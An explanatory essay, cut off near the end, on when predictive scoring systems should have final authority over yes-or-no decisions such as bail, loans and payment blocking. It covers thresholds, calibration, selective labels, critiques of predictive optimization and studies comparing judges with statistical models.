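# When predictive systems should not have the final say: yes-or-no decisions in fast-changing conditions

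## Scores, thresholds and the final say

Courts, lenders, payment firms and public agencies make many binary decisions, which have only two possible outcomes: detain or release, lend or refuse, block or allow. For many of these decisions, they now use predictive systems, software that uses records of earlier cases to estimate the likelihood of an event such as a missed court date, a default or fraud in a new case. Sometimes an official reads the estimate and then decides. Sometimes the estimate triggers the outcome directly, and a person looks at the case only if somebody complains. A system has final authority when its decision takes effect without a person deciding the case first, even if the decision can be appealed later.

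Predictive systems learn from past records, which can be a poor guide when conditions change. Fraudsters adopt new methods, or a recession changes who can repay a loan, and the old patterns stop holding while decisions continue at the same pace. The amount of harm depends on details that are easy to overlook, such as where someone set the cut-off and whether anyone ever finds out that a refusal was wrong.

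### From a record to an action

The process starts with choosing what to predict and collecting past cases with recorded outcomes. The recorded outcome is often a stand-in for what people care about. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of arrests. Police data show whom officers arrested, not who committed a crime, so a model meant to predict crime usually predicts arrests.

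A learning procedure then works out which recorded features go together with the outcome and how much weight to give each. The result is the model, which gives each new case a score, ideally a probability. *Classification*, another chapter of the textbook, compares this ideal score to a lookup table that gives, for each combination of recorded features, the frequency of the outcome among people who share them. The last part is the threshold, the score at which the decision switches from one action to the other.

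American courts use the Public Safety Assessment when they decide whether to release someone before trial, and its scoring is simple enough to follow by hand. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) helps courts adopt the tool. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions. It uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge, criminal history and past court attendance. One of its outputs is a yes-or-no "violence flag", meant to mark people who are more likely to be arrested again for a violent offence. The point tables in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give 2 points for a current violent charge, 1 more if the person is 20 or younger, 1 for another pending charge, 1 for any prior conviction, and 1 or 2 for prior violent convictions. A person is flagged at four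 points or more.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Suppose police arrest two people, aged 20 and 21, on violent charges. Each has one earlier conviction, for something non-violent, and no other pending charge. The 20-year-old has four points and a flag, while the 21-year-old has three points and no flag. A judge who looked only at the flag would see two different kinds of defendant, although their records differ only in age. That judge would also see no difference between a defendant with four points and one with seven.

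The flag also doesn't show how large the risk is. APPR's *PSA Research* summarises a study of more than 60,000 cases in Harris County, Texas, in which 10.2% of people with the flag had a new violent arrest, against 3.6% of those without it. The flag is informative, since the rate was roughly three times as high among flagged people. But about nine in ten of them had no such arrest, and "yes" is a poor summary of a 10% risk. The tool's six-point scale for new arrests of any kind preserves more information. In New Jersey, 9% of people who scored 1 faced a new charge while on release, and 53% of those who scored 6 did. Any single threshold on that scale would group together people with quite different rates.

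Some information is lost before a system produces a score. The chapter on legitimacy describes a system that assessed sick people for a state-provided caregiver. The form had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee. No choice of threshold can fix this kind of error, though someone reading the file might have caught it immediately.

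### Three levels of authority

The same score can have very different powers, depending on what the institution around it does with the result.

**The system advises.** This is the official role of the Public Safety Assessment. APPR states that the assessment recommends neither release nor detention and that the judge, who also has the evidence and both sides' arguments, always makes the final decision. Each jurisdiction writes its own matrix to turn the scores into suggested conditions of release, and a matrix can easily go from informing the judge to recommending a decision. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, some cells of the matrix were labeled "Detain or Release with Maximum Conditions" until April 2023, when the authorities renamed them as the highest supervision level because the tool was never meant to recommend detention. Severson and Ferguson (2024), in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo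 County's Public Safety Assessment*, found that 17.8% of the 22,387 cases they studied fell in those cells, and all of those defendants were released for a time.

**The system decides unless someone overrules it.** Suppose a bank holds every transfer that scores above its threshold and cancels it after an hour unless an analyst releases it. Analysts formally have the final say on every held transfer. But if they have time to open only a third of the queue, the other two thirds are cancelled on their scores alone, so the system has the final say on those. The system's level of authority therefore depends on staffing as well as design, and it can change on a busy afternoon even if the policy stays the same.

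**The system decides alone.** Upstart, a lending company, claims that over 75% of its loan decisions are fully automated. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, cite the figure among the selling points of several such products; it is the company's own number. In those cases no loan officer stands between the score and the outcome. (Whether a decision counts in law as solely automated is a separate matter, with its own tests.)

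### An example: one million payments

A hypothetical payment firm handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model blocks payments without human review, and each block takes effect at the moment of payment. The model catches 90% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
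| Allowed | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 9,990 honest payments the model blocks are false positives, and the 100 frauds it lets through are false negatives. In other settings, a false positive is a borrower refused a loan who would have repaid it, or a defendant detained who would not have offended. A false negative is a default or an offence that the system failed to predict.

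Precision is the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly. Here it is 900 out of 10,890, or 8.3%, even though the model wrongly flags only 1% of honest payments. There are 999,000 honest payments, so that 1% produces 9,990 false alarms, about eleven times the number of frauds caught. When the cases a firm is looking for are rare, most alarms will be false unless the false positive rate is tiny.

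This model has to be judged by the cost of its mistakes, because accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, ignores that cost. The model makes 10,090 mistakes a day. A firm that blocked nothing would make only 1,000, and so would be more accurate, but it would stop no fraud. Suppose a wrongful block costs £20 in staff time and lost business, and a missed fraud costs £380. Blocking nothing then costs £380,000 a day. With the model, the firm loses £38,000 to the 100 missed frauds and £199,800 to wrongful blocks. The total is £237,800 a day, which is £142,200 less than the cost of blocking nothing.

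### Where the threshold should lie

The same two costs determine where the threshold ought to be. Consider a single payment with probability p of being fraudulent. If the firm allows it, the expected cost is p × £380. If the firm blocks it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × £20. Blocking is cheaper when

p × 380 > (1 − p) × 20, that is, when p > 20 / (20 + 380) = 5%.

This is the break-even probability, which equals the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative. The standard source is *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), in which the computer scientist Charles Elkan derived a version that also allows for the costs of correct decisions. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the short form used here. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If both errors cost the same, it is 50%.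 If a missed fraud costs nineteen times as much as a wrongful block, it drops to 5%, and the firm does best by blocking payments even when nineteen in twenty of them are honest. Elkan notes that it can be rational to refuse a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

His own card example shows how much the threshold depends on the size of the payment. He supposes that refusing a fraud is worth $20 to the bank, refusing an honest customer costs it $20, approving a fraud loses the whole amount, and approving an honest payment earns 2%. The break-even probability of fraud is then about 23% for a $50 payment and under 4% for a $1,000 payment. The flat £380 in the invented example is a simplification, and a firm that used one threshold for payments of every size would earn less than it could.

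Precision and the break-even probability are easy to confuse because both are percentages of fraud among suspicious payments. Precision is an average over all the payments the model flags. At 8.3%, it is above the break-even 5%, so the model produces a net gain; at exactly 5%, the gain would be zero. But the break-even rule applies to each payment separately. An average of 8.3% could combine some payments at 60% with a great many at 2%, and the firm would lose money on every payment at 2% even while the daily total showed a gain.

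The result also depends on the assumed £20 cost of a wrongful block. If the cost is more than about £34, once we count the customers who leave and the traveller stranded without a working card, this model at this setting is worse than no model. Elkan warns of a related accounting error. A well-known German credit dataset came with a cost table in which refusing a good borrower cost 1 and refusing a bad one cost nothing, although the bank keeps its money in both cases. The forgone profit belongs in the comparison, but it must be measured from the same baseline as the other costs. The formula also doesn't determine whose costs to include. A firm that counts only its own losses will get a lower threshold, and block more people, than one that also counts its customers' losses.

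All of this assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted rates match the actual ones. If it gives a group of cases a 20% risk, the predicted outcome should occur in about 20% of them. A model can rank cases correctly without being calibrated. It could sort payments perfectly from safest to riskiest and still assign 5% to payments whose true risk is 2%, and the firm would then block them at a loss. *To do or not to do* (2021) makes calibration an explicit condition of using a cost-based threshold, and *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that with overconfident probabilities such a threshold no longer guarantees any particular error rate. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple and common method, tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme, so he advises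 finding the working threshold by trial on real data.

Validation studies of such tools most often quote the area under the curve (AUC), which measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Public Safety Assessment had an AUC between 0.62 and 0.65 in Fulton County, Georgia, according to APPR. Its AUC would be the same if every probability behind the scores were wrong by a factor of two.

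### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Comparing a model's predictions with what happened shows whether it is well calibrated. In a changing environment, this check has to be frequent because of drift, which is a change over time in the cases a model receives or in how their features relate to the outcome. A model that is well calibrated in March can be poorly calibrated by June, even if nobody has changed it.

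One obstacle to checking predictions is label delay, the time between a decision and learning whether the prediction was right. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a software tutorial that uses card fraud as its main example, points out that a card issuer has to accept or reject a transaction before it can find out whether the transaction was fraudulent. With a loan, the wait can last most of the repayment period.

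The other obstacle is worse because waiting does not remove it. When a lender refuses an applicant, nobody learns whether that applicant would have repaid. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Earlier decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. Their example is bail, where a defendant can miss a court date only if a judge has released them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that where release depends on money, the defendant's ability to pay also affects which outcomes are recorded.

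Severson and Ferguson had to leave out 9,901 closed cases in which the defendant spent no time in the community before the case ended. In Fulton County, 13,965 people stayed in jail for their whole pretrial period, and nearly 40% of them had scored 1 or 2, the lowest risk scores on the scale for missing court. We cannot tell from the records whether the judges had good reasons that the nine factors do not capture, or whether thousands of people who would have come to court sat in jail.

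D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to automate small loans. He could check the model where it refused loans that the human loan officers had made, because repayment data existed, but not where it would have made loans that they had refused. He then explains a theorem by Ben-Michael and colleagues about the size of this uncertainty, which in the simplest case is proportional to the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the model would accept. If that share is 10% and both kinds of error count equally, then on those applicants the model might make anywhere from ten more to ten fewer errors per hundred applications than the officers did. D'Amour also notes that the lender bears the losses from defaults, which it can observe, while wrongly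 refused applicants bear the harm from the other kind of error, which nobody observes.

The invented payment firm is in the same position. The table above gives 9,990 wrongful blocks because the example stipulates them. A real firm would know that it had blocked 10,890 payments and that some customers had complained, but it would have to guess how many of the others were thieves. It can't measure its precision directly unless it deliberately lets a few flagged payments through to see what happens. Human decision-makers create the same gap, but one officer approves what another would refuse, and this inconsistency provides some evidence. A system that applies one threshold to everybody removes that evidence.

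A prediction, or a decision based on it, can also change the predicted outcome, an effect called performativity. The textbook account in *Classification* assumes this doesn't happen, but notes that the assumption often fails. For example, a school that predicts a student will drop out may step in and prevent it. Wang and colleagues cite research on the opposite effect, in which higher bail, set because of a predicted risk of reoffending, made reoffending more likely.

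People who agree on these definitions still disagree about when a system should have the final say. Wang and colleagues hold that decisions based on predictions about individuals are illegitimate by default, and that the developer must show how a given system avoids the usual flaws. The opposing view is that a model should decide wherever it makes fewer or less serious errors than the people it would replace. A more cautious proposal is to automate only the clear cases and have the model refer the rest to a person. Where harm is done in seconds, as with payments, there is a case for letting the system block at once and having people review the block afterwards. The disagreement is mostly about facts: how quickly predictions become outdated and how soon anyone can tell, how reliable a model must be before it decides alone, and whether human reviewers and appeals catch its errors. In some fields,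 the law rules out one or more of these arrangements regardless of those facts.

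## The case against letting predictions decide

Two separate arguments support a presumption against giving a predictive system the final say. The first is that predictions about individuals usually fall short of the accuracy, fairness and savings their sellers promise. The second is that, even when the predictions are good, someone facing detention or a refused loan deserves to have their own case judged by a person who can listen to them and give reasons.

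Wang and colleagues argue that "predictive optimization" fails to keep the promises made for it. They use the term for cases where machine learning produces a rule that predicts a future outcome, and somebody uses the prediction to make a decision about an individual. A college meets this definition if it uses machine learning to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best predictions. A college that admits everyone above a certain test score doesn't meet it, because people wrote the rule. A college that trains a model to copy its admissions officers doesn't meet it either, because the model automates their judgement rather than predicting an outcome.

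A system can meet the definition without having final authority. The paper's leading example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk for American courts, where a judge still makes the decision. But the authors say their objections apply more strongly the closer a practice comes to the pure type. The objections therefore apply fully to a system that decides alone, and less strongly to a score that a person weighs among other factors.

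### From 387 sources to eight systems

The authors collected 387 news reports, papers, web pages and descriptions of data-science contests, and found 47 potential examples of predictive optimization. They chose eight that were still in use, well enough documented to criticise, and important in people's lives. Besides COMPAS and Upstart's lending model, these were

- the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a county decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment
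- HireVue, which assesses job applicants
- EAB Navigate, which identifies students likely to drop out
- Facebook's suicide prediction
- Optum's ImpactPro, which selects patients for extra care
- Velogica, which assesses applicants for life insurance.

According to a short account of the project, *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, the team read over 100 papers on the shortcomings of such systems and settled on seven objections. They then checked each objection against each system and concluded that it applied in all 56 cases.

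That result is weaker than it sounds. In the 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues mark only 22 of the 56 combinations as resting on concrete evidence. For the other 34, including all seven for Velogica, they had partial or circumstantial evidence, such as findings about a similar system or their own analysis. They blame some developers' secrecy and a lack of published research, which is plausible, but a company's silence doesn't show that its product has a given flaw. They also drew the objections from past controversies, so the objections were likely to fit well-known controversial systems. The review makes a good case for demanding evidence from developers, but a much weaker case that every system of this type fails.

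### Seven objections

**An accurate prediction can lead to a poor decision.** A college's model may correctly predict that two students will leave, one because she is failing and the other because he is moving to another city. Tutoring would help only one of them, and the model can't distinguish them. In the courts, Wang and colleagues cite research in which simple reminders reduced missed court dates. A tool that predicts who will miss court does nothing to bring that option to anyone's attention. (All four authors later joined the much larger group behind *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, which argues for moving from prediction towards the choice of intervention.)

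**The model predicts a stand-in for what matters.** ImpactPro was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted healthcare costs. Black patients tended to have lower costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the system underestimated their needs. The usual explanation is that the developers chose a bad proxy. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* also raises the possibility that the healthcare system's actual goal was to cut costs, in which case the problem was the goal rather than the proxy.

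**The training data may not match the place where the tool is used.** In some jurisdictions that use the Public Safety Assessment, the rate of new violent offences is less than a tenth of the rate in the tool's training data. Wang and colleagues say that this makes its risk thresholds badly miscalibrated there and leads to too many people being detained. Past treatment can also distort the data. One hospital model predicted that asthma patients had a low risk of readmission, but their risk was low because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care. Using the model to withhold care from them would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low.

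**Individual lives are hard to predict.** Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. A linear model with two features also roughly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137. Developers' own figures can be much too optimistic. Epic, a healthcare software company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. A 2021 study measured 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling that version.

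**Errors fall unevenly on different groups.** Some of this inequality is mathematical. Suppose a calibrated tool puts every defendant in either a high band, with a 60% risk of a new arrest, or a low band, with a 20% risk. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 in group A and 300 in group B will be arrested again. To match those totals, the high band must contain 750 people from group A but only 250 from group B. If the court detains everyone in the high band, it detains 300 of the 500 people in group A who would not have been arrested again, or 60%. In group B it detains 100 of 700, or 14%, even though the scores mean the same thing in both groups and the threshold is the same. Unless the predictions are perfect, no calibrated tool can equalise both false positive and false negative rates between groups whose underlying rates differ.

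In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) recalls that the news organisation ProPublica found that the COMPAS tool's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones, although the tool met other standards of fairness, including calibration.

**People can't effectively challenge the result.** A glitch in the Allegheny tool produced some wrong risk scores. The families under investigation didn't know about the error, so they had no way to correct it. Wang and colleagues argue that a meaningful challenge requires access to the data, an explanation of the model and staff to review the complaint. Paying for these reduces the savings that made automation attractive. Narayanan describes a pattern in which vendors sell a tool as fully automated and then, when it makes errors, point to fine print that requires a person to always make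 the final decision.

**People adapt to the measure.** The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal." The safer answer is easy to guess, and the developer acknowledges that some people may fake their responses. Adaptation can do damage even when nobody cheats. A proposed scheme for allocating kidneys ranked patients by the years of life they would gain from a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a transplant. This would have weakened the incentive for patients to look after their kidneys, which was one reason the scheme was rejected.

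Some of these objections matter more than others in deciding who should have the final say. Bad proxies and unequal errors remain a problem even if a judge reads the score, and the judge may not notice them. The objection about challenging decisions becomes much stronger when no person examines the case before the decision takes effect.

### Would more data help?

Collecting more data and building better models may not overcome the objection about unpredictability. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a mass collaboration that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, models used thousands of data points about each child from a study that followed the children over time. According to Wang and colleagues, the machine-learning models still could not accurately predict the children's well-being, and they did about as well as simple linear models with only a few variables.

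This is strong evidence against assuming that a more detailed file and a more complex method will produce an accurate prediction. It is weaker evidence about any particular lender or court, because predicting a child's well-being years later is different from predicting a missed loan payment, and each kind of prediction needs its own test. The comparison was also only between two kinds of model. If a model with a few variables does as well as one with thousands, the added complexity improves accuracy very little, but a caseworker with the same file might do better or worse than both models.

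Even people who study the limits to prediction have not settled how far those limits extend. In *Limits to prediction*, which introduced a Princeton course on the subject, Narayanan and Salganik (2020) told their students that they disagreed with each other in places.

The Allegheny tool shows why an accuracy figure needs checking before anyone relies on it. In 2017 its developers compared it to a mammogram and reported 77% accuracy in predicting whether a child would enter care within two years of an investigation. They later found that the original estimates were too high because of data leakage, in which a model is trained on information it should not have had.

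### What would rebut the presumption

Wang and colleagues want to reverse the burden of proof. Critics now usually have to show that a system is harmful after an institution has deployed it. Under the proposal, the developer and the institution would have to justify the system before deployment, using a rubric of 27 questions, two to five for each objection. Developers who couldn't give satisfactory answers would not be allowed to go ahead. Activists and journalists could use the same questions to challenge a system already in use.

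Wang and colleagues have softened the wording of their claim. In their 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate." In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they say instead that it fails "on its own terms," and that the objections challenge whether the eight applications should be deployed. They still demand that developers carry the burden of evidence.

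Even the draft allows for exceptions. A travel agency may predict who wants a holiday and advertise to them, since little depends on the result. The bar is higher when

- the state makes the decision
- the person can't go elsewhere
- the consequences are severe
- the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity.

Pretrial detention meets all four conditions, while a loan refusal by one of many lenders meets fewer. According to the draft, a flawed system may still be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, would keep the same flaws or cause other serious harm.

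When a system wrongly blocks a card payment, the stakes are usually low, though they depend on what the payment was for. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, which shares two authors with the paper by Wang and colleagues, treats fraud detection as a low-stakes use, partly because American cardholders' liability is capped at $50 under certain conditions. But the cap only protects people from fraud that the bank misses. It doesn't help an honest customer whose payment is wrongly blocked, which is the error that can happen when the system has the final say.

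A dispute about surgery shows how hard it would be to meet the burden of proof. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proposed using predicted mortality to decide which older patients should receive hip and knee replacements. By their estimate, replacing the riskiest 10% of recipients with lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died. Wang and colleagues point out that this is nearly four mistaken postponements for every futile operation avoided, and doubt that patients would accept a rule that gets about 80% of these decisions wrong.

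The ratio alone doesn't show whether the policy is worthwhile. By the break-even reasoning that applies to blocked payments, it is worthwhile if one futile operation does more harm than about 3.7 postponements. A stronger objection is that patients differ in how much they would gain from surgery and how much risk they would accept, and the proposal included no way to ask them. To rebut the presumption, a developer would need evidence of how much harm each kind of error does, as well as a good error rate.

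There is some evidence about how much harm detention does. Narayanan describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even short detention does grave harm, so a defendant would have to pose an extremely high risk of serious crime to justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk assessment tool could identify such people. Narayanan acknowledges that other survey methods might give different answers, but this is a much more direct objection to automatic detention than a vendor's exaggeration.

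### A judgement of one's own case

Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would be just if it had shown no racial disparity, and notes that many objections would remain. One is that detaining people because of what they might do arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents, who can still choose to obey the law. He considers this worth debating and does not claim to have resolved it. Greater accuracy would not answer the objection, which concerns how the state may treat someone who hasn't yet done anything.

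The demand for individual judgement is easy to overstate. All prediction involves generalising from other people, a point that *When is automated decision making legitimate?* takes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. An insurer may charge the owner of a red sports car more because such cars have more accidents, even if this owner drives superbly. If the insurer installs a black box to record her driving, it can interpret the recording only by comparing it with recordings of other drivers. A human underwriter who takes her skill into account also relies on experience of other people. Treating her as an individual therefore can't mean avoiding generalisation. A more defensible demand is that the decision-maker consider relevant facts that distinguish her from the group.

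Schauer answers that decision-makers may ignore some of these facts when collecting them costs more than it is worth. That is reasonable if a lender would have to investigate every applicant's life, but less convincing when the applicant already has the information and would gladly supply it. According to the textbook, automation often saves money by removing the applicant's chance to supply it. A borrower can tell a loan officer that her credit file contains a mistake, but an online form may have no place to report it.

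Some relevant facts also have moral weight that a prediction does not capture. A death in the family can lead to financial trouble, which is statistically linked to a higher chance of an insurance claim. Many American states limit how far car insurers can take such events into account, because the bereaved person did nothing to deserve worse treatment. A more accurate model would be more likely to pick up the connection and so do what these laws are meant to prevent.

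The individual-justice argument requires that a person have the authority to act on their judgment of a case. Narayanan retells the story of Viana Ferguson, a Facebook moderator who saw a post showing a Black child in a white family, with a caption implying that the child was their pet. She saw at once that it was racist, but her manager would not remove it, apparently because no rule covered an insult that came from the combination of the picture and the words. Ferguson understood the case but had no authority to act on her understanding. An official who can only confirm a system's output is just as unable to help a defendant or borrower, even when the official can see that the output is wrong.

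### What 777 people preferred

Some evidence suggests that the public shares this attachment to human judgement. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) recruited 777 people in the United States through an online survey service and randomly assigned each to one of four scenarios. They then asked how acceptable it would be for a human and for an automated system to make the assessment. The table shows the share who chose a rating on the acceptable side of a five-point scale.

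| Scenario | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Health insurance | 49% | 48% |

The preference for humans was statistically significant in every scenario except insurance. It was large for jobs and mortgages and small for prison sentences, where fewer than half found even the human decision acceptable. In their comments, participants said people could recognise grey areas, such as the case of a gig worker or immigrant without a long credit history. The quotation in the paper's title comes from a participant in the prison scenario explaining why a record of high risk might not determine someone's future. Participants also worried about human prejudice and moods, and many credited automated systems with objectivity and speed.

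Other answers weaken the survey as evidence that people prefer fairness to efficiency. When Bosri and colleagues asked people to trade accuracy against bias, 80% in the prison scenario favoured accuracy, and 45% chose the option with the strongest bias. However, the paper's example of bias is favouritism towards brunettes, and people might have been less tolerant of racial favouritism. Respondents from minority groups were less accepting of automated sentencing than other respondents, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers tested several such differences, so it could easily be due to chance.

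People's preferences matter because a court or lender that the public regards as illegitimate will face resistance. If most people want a human to decide on their mortgage, a lender has a reason to offer one. But the survey cannot show that humans make better decisions. Participants considered hypothetical cases, and the researchers did not know which of them had been through a similar case themselves. Someone who likes the idea of a sympathetic loan officer might change their mind after dealing with an unsympathetic one.

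### Human institutions also sort and err

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that automated decisions should be compared with an organisation's procedures rather than with one official's reasoning. Lending, hiring and admissions decisions rarely depend on one person's thinking. Organisations make them through rules, defined roles and opportunities for correction, and they require officials to give reasons because people are biased and hard to read. Officials also put people into categories, and their reasoning can be as opaque as any model's, which is a reason for having these protections. Software that takes over the work should have to provide them too, even if this may seem to hold it unfairly to a higher standard than officials.

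Wang and colleagues add that categories written by people can be easier to understand and debate. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, the United States gave priority to groups such as older people and health workers. The public could argue about the order and see roughly when their turn would come. The categories could also reflect the view that health workers deserved early protection because of the risks they had taken, which a model that ranked everyone by their risk of death would have left out. However, Narayanan cites a study which argued that vaccinating the most socially active people first could have saved vastly more lives.

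Hand-written rules also fail in ways that are harder to defend. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang found that American housing authorities gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rent burdens and rarely explained why, although helping those households seems closer to the purpose of housing assistance. Wang and colleagues accept that traditional rules can be crude and untested, but say that institutions could test them. They also cite evidence that well-designed formulas a person can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. Where no method can predict well who will succeed, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

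A simple formula makes the rule easier to understand, but it does not give people an individual judgement of their case, because an institution can apply a points table based on nine facts as automatically as a complex model. These replies also do not establish that officials make fewer mistakes than predictive systems. The finding that untrained people could match COMPAS is evidence against the tool's supposed expertise, but it does not show whether trained judges do any better.

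## The case for the model where it outperforms people

Untrained people may be able to match COMPAS, but courts and lenders employ judges and loan officers, so the strongest case for automatic decisions concerns how well those professionals predict. A court has to detain or release every defendant, and a lender has to answer every applicant, so if they don't use a model, a person will make those decisions and will get some of them wrong. If a model would wrongly detain fewer people than a judge does and miss no more offences, keeping the judge in charge means jailing some people who could safely have been released. Anyone who defends that arrangement needs to explain what those people gain from it.

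"Errs less" has to account for how much harm each error does, as it did for the payment firm. The argument is for giving the final say to whoever's mistakes do less harm in total, so it doesn't justify giving a tool that authority unless the tool beats the people it would replace.

### Formulas against experts

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or reoffending on parole. The formulas almost always did as well as the experts or better. In a 2000 meta-analysis, William Grove and colleagues pooled the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies,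 and the experts in 6% to 16%.

Grove and colleagues also found that the experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview. This is awkward for anyone who values a hearing mainly because it should lead to better predictions. (It is no objection to valuing a hearing for other reasons.)

A formula doesn't have to be complex to outperform people. *Psychological AI* describes a method for predicting missed court dates that selects a few features, fits a weight to each and rounds the weights, on the theory that giving up some precision can improve predictions in uncertain conditions. A formula also always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas a tired expert may not.

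In many of the 136 studies, though, neither the formula nor the people were substantially more accurate, so accuracy can't settle which should decide. The formula is faster and cheaper, but anyone who wants to be heard has a reason to prefer a person.

### New York's judges

In the best-known modern comparison, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on bail decisions in New York City and tested whether it could choose whom to jail better than the judges had. The data covered arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) later analysed the same records in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* and counted 1,460,462 cases, of which 758,027 involved a decision to detain or release.

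The records contain no outcomes for defendants whom the judges jailed, a problem known as selective labels. Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using the way courts assign cases. Judges who work the same shifts in the same courtroom are assigned defendants more or less at random, so they see similar defendants, but some judges are stricter than others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that lenient judges release 85 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 75. The researchers start with the 85 people whom the lenient judges released, because the records show what those people did next. They count the ten whom the model rates riskiest as jailed, which leaves 75. They then compare missed court dates among those 75 and among the 75 whom the strict judges released. Both groups come from similar defendants, and both methods jail 25 in 100, so any difference comes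 from the choice of whom to jail.

This comparison can only test a policy of jailing more people than the lenient judges did, because it has no data on how the defendants those judges jailed would have behaved if released. To simulate a policy for the whole city, the researchers had to estimate the behaviour of jailed defendants from that of released defendants with similar records.

In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the share of defendants in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing court, the risk that New York judges were supposed to consider. The researchers also found reductions in every category of offence they examined, including violent ones. They found that the city could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

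These are large effects, and the second is hard to dismiss on moral grounds because it would mean far fewer people in jail. But they are upper figures from a simulation, and a judge might have good reasons to depart from the model's ranking. She might care more about violence than about missed appointments, or know something about the defendant that isn't in the records.

Rambachan and Ludwig tested whether any private information, combined with any consistent way of weighing the harm of jail against the harm of a missed court date, could justify each judge's decisions. Suppose a judge jails some defendants from a low-risk group and releases others from a high-risk group. At most 15% of those she jailed would have missed court, while 40% of those she released did. If she considers jail equally bad for both groups, her choices can't both be justified, because any weighing that justifies jail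 at a 15% risk also justifies it at 40%.

Among the 25 busiest judges, who heard 243,118 cases between them, at least 20% failed the test. They underreacted to risk, treating low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. When Rambachan and Ludwig simulated replacing these judges with a statistical rule, the results were at least as good as the judges' across a range of assumptions about how heavily to weigh the downsides of detention.

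The test relies on an assumption about which facts, such as age, race or the seriousness of the charge, can affect how much a judge minds jailing someone. If other facts in the record also matter to her, she could fail the test without making a prediction mistake. The 20% figure is also a minimum. But the test found no clear mistake by many of the other judges, so the result supports replacing, or at least helping, some judges. Rambachan and Ludwig say that judges will remain the final decision-makers, and describe full compliance with the tool as a thought exercise.

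### The price of inconsistent judges

The random assignment that makes these studies possible also gives a reason to doubt human judgement. If judges receive similar cases and release different shares of them, some defendants go to jail because of which judge was on shift. With the invented release rates of 85% and 75%, at least ten in every hundred defendants would have had a different outcome before the other kind of judge, even with the same charge and record.

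A single model with a single threshold would treat all defendants with the same record alike. This would be fairer even if the model were no more accurate than the average judge, and a court that refuses automation gives up that gain in fairness.

A consistent model also repeats its mistakes. If one loan officer wrongly refuses an applicant, another may approve her the next day, but if every lender in town buys the same model and it scores her too low, they will all refuse her. Consistency is therefore a stronger argument for the model where a person gets only one decision, as with bail, than where people can apply elsewhere.

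### Who made the better car loans

Unlike the bail researchers, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams could use a randomized experiment in *Rise of the Machines* (2025). It assigned car loan applications either to human underwriters, who decide whether to lend and on what terms, or to an automated system. The sample was 140,000 applications, according to the 2020 working paper. Because the assignment was random, neither side could have done better simply by receiving safer borrowers.

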